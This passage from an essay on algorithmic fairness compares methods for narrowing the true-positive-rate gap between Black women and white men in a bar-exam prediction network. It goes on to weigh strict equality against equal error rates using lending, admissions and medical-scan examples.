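Levelling down is not inevitable, however. Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict which law students would pass the bar exam. They added artificial training examples that contained only protected attributes, paired with random outcomes, to discourage the network from relying on those attributes. These were the results for two cells:

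| | TPR, Black women | TPR, white men | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 77% | 96% | 87% |
| Protected attributes removed | 83% | 96% | 86% |
| More copies of minority examples | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Artificial examples added | 90% | 94% | 86% |

The artificial examples reduced the gap from 19 points to 4, mostly by raising the TPR for Black women. Copying minority examples reduced it to 6, but mostly by lowering the TPR for white men. An auditor who saw only the gaps would think the two methods were nearly equivalent. The table doesn't show whether the first method made better predictions for Black women or predicted "pass" more often, which would also raise their FPR.

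Defenders of strict equality can reply that a measure of inequality should not improve merely because everyone is doing better. If an organisation closes a gap by harming people, the organisation is at fault, and an auditor can expose this by publishing each group's rates before and after the change. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives also supports strict equality, because a rule that accepts a large gap in exchange for a small improvement gives the lender less reason to collect better data.

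Defenders of equal error rates can also reply that some places are limited. A university with a fixed number of places that admits more qualified Black women must admit fewer other people, so the best-off group's TPR may have to fall for another group to gain. But this doesn't apply to software that reads medical scans, because missing more tumours in one group does nothing for patients in another. A hospital would do better to keep the more accurate readings while it works on improving the TPR for the group where it is lowest.
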